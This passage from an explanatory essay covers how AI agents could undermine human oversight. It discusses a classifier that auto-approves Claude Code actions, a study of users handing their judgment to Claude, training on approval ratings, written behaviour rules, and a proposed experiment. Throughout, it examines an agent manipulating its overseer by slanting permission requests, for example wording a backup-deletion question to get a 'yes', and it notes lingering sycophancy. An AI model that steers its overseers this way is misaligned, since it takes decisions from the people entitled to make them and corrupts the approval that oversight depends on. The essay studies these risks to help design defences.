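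The classifier can catch an obviously dangerous command more reliably than Dana can at the end of a long morning. But it can't account for her needing the files for an audit unless somebody has given it that information, and its approval doesn't count as hers. Anthropic says that Claude may still ask the user directly after a block, and that Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

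### When people ask the AI what to do

An overseer can also hand the decision back by asking an AI what she should say. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for people handing over their judgment. A smaller model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. For each remaining conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 rated three risks as none, mild, moderate or severe. The risks were that the user might come to believe false things, leave moral judgments to the AI, or let it take over actions that express the user's values.

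Anthropic gives approximate rates in its summary of the research:

| Risk in the conversation | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| value judgments handed over | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| actions handed over | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% for software development. When Sharma and colleagues checked the grades against human ones, more than 95% were within one level. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, so the table is better for judging rough frequency than for precise counts.

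Users mostly asked for this kind of help. They wanted to know what to do or write, and usually accepted the reply with little resistance. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives, then regretted it and said the words weren't their own. Sharma and colleagues found signs of people acting against their own values in this way in 0.018% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the AI.

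These conversations suggest a way for deference to collapse without premise 4, since nobody has to choose a framing to get a particular answer. Suppose Dana's agent sends her a neutral question about the backups. She pastes it into a chat with the same model, asks what to reply and copies the answer. Her "yes" then depends on the model's view, even though the agent asked honestly. The study covered consumer chats rather than permission requests, so it doesn't show how often overseers do this.

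Taking an AI's advice isn't always a failure of judgment, and Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an AI need not disempower anyone. Dana might reasonably rely on an AI to tell her whether a file format is obsolete, but decide for herself whether the firm still needs the files. The danger of disempowerment is greater if she also asks it what she should care about.

### Training on people's approval

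Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies. If people give higher ratings to an AI that makes their decisions for them, training could teach it to do so. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with a moderate or severe risk were more likely than average to be rated thumbs up.

Users gave below-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that weren't theirs, but above-average ratings to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Training on these ratings would therefore tend to discourage influence that people notice and regret, while rewarding some that they don't notice. This is only a correlation, since users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated different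 replies.

Developers often use people's ratings to train a preference model rather than training the AI on them directly. The preference model learns to predict which replies people prefer and then scores new ones. Sharma and colleagues tested such a model on 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment. For each conversation, they generated 32 replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger subsets. If the model favoured replies that took over the user's judgment, it should have picked them more often as the subsets grew, but how often it picked them did not change much.

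So training with that preference model wouldn't strongly push an AI to take over people's decisions, but it wouldn't reliably correct an AI that already did. Both results concern advice that users had asked for. An agent whose reward depended on getting requests approved would have a more direct incentive to seek a "yes", and these experiments don't show whether it would learn to slant the wording of its requests.

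### Written rules and how models behave

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often generate training data from such documents. How well a rule works probably depends on whether the model can tell when the rule applies.

Written rules about when to ask can work very well. *DelegationBench* gave three models written policies that settled whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. The same models were much less consistent when the instructions left the matter open. A firm that wants its agent to ask before every permanent deletion should therefore state that rule in the instructions rather than rely on the agent's general caution.

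A rule about how to ask is harder to write. A ban on false statements wouldn't catch "Shall I free space by clearing out-of-date backups?", because every word may be true. A ban on manipulation should catch it if the agent chose the wording to get a "yes", but the agent has to recognise that this was its reason. Designers could instead require every deletion request to state whether other copies exist, whether the action is reversible and what the agent recommends. An auditor could check these statements against the log. The agent would still control the order and tone, but it would lose its easiest way of misleading Dana.

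*HumanAgencyBench* provides some independent evidence on how models treat people's choices. It used simulated users to test 25 models on six behaviours, and found low to moderate support for human agency. In its test of value manipulation, a user has an eccentric priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. The model should help the user follow that priority, not steer them towards the money. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on this test.

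That matters for an overseer whose reasons seem odd to others. Dana might want to keep a useless folder because a former colleague made it, and a model with conventional views about disk space might word its question to persuade her to delete it. But some of the tested models date from 2024, and steering an imaginary user towards money is very different from slanting a permission request.

Anthropic reports that sycophantic behaviour, such as flattery and too-ready agreement, has declined from one generation of its models to the next but has not disappeared. Even an agent that no longer flattered Dana or repeated her opinions back to her could still steer her by slanting its questions so that she repeated the agent's opinions.

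### Separating the overseer's information from the agent's preference

None of these studies independently varied the overseer's private knowledge and the agent's preference to see which one the answer followed. An experiment could do this with the backup example. Each participant would run a small simulated firm with an agent looking after its server. A random half would learn privately that they need last year's files, and the other half that they don't. The researchers would pay participants according to whether the files were handled correctly, to give them a reason to care.

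In a separate randomization, the researchers would give half of the agents a stated preference for clearing the disk and the other half a preference for keeping the files. The preference must carry no information about what the participant needs, because otherwise a sensible participant should consider it. Each agent would then decide whether to ask, what to propose and how to word it. The researchers would record what happened to the files rather than count approvals.

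The experiment would measure how much more often the files survive when the participant needs them, and how much more often they survive when the agent favors keeping them. If deference works, the first difference is large and the second is close to zero. In the invented figures used earlier, the differences were 80 and 0 points for a neutral question, and 58 and 38 points for leaning ones. With as many participants as Anthropic had testers, the margin of error on each difference would be about 6 points at most, small enough to tell those results apart.

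Some participants could see a fixed form instead of the agent's own question, which would show how much of the agent's influence came from its wording. Some agents could receive a record of the participant's earlier answers, which would test whether knowing a person makes her easier to steer. Other agents could be told to choose their wording only for accuracy and relevance, as an honest asker would. Smith and colleagues told their agents to influence the overseer. The agents here should have a preference but no such instruction, because designers need to know whether an agent that merely prefers one answer will start to steer people towards it.
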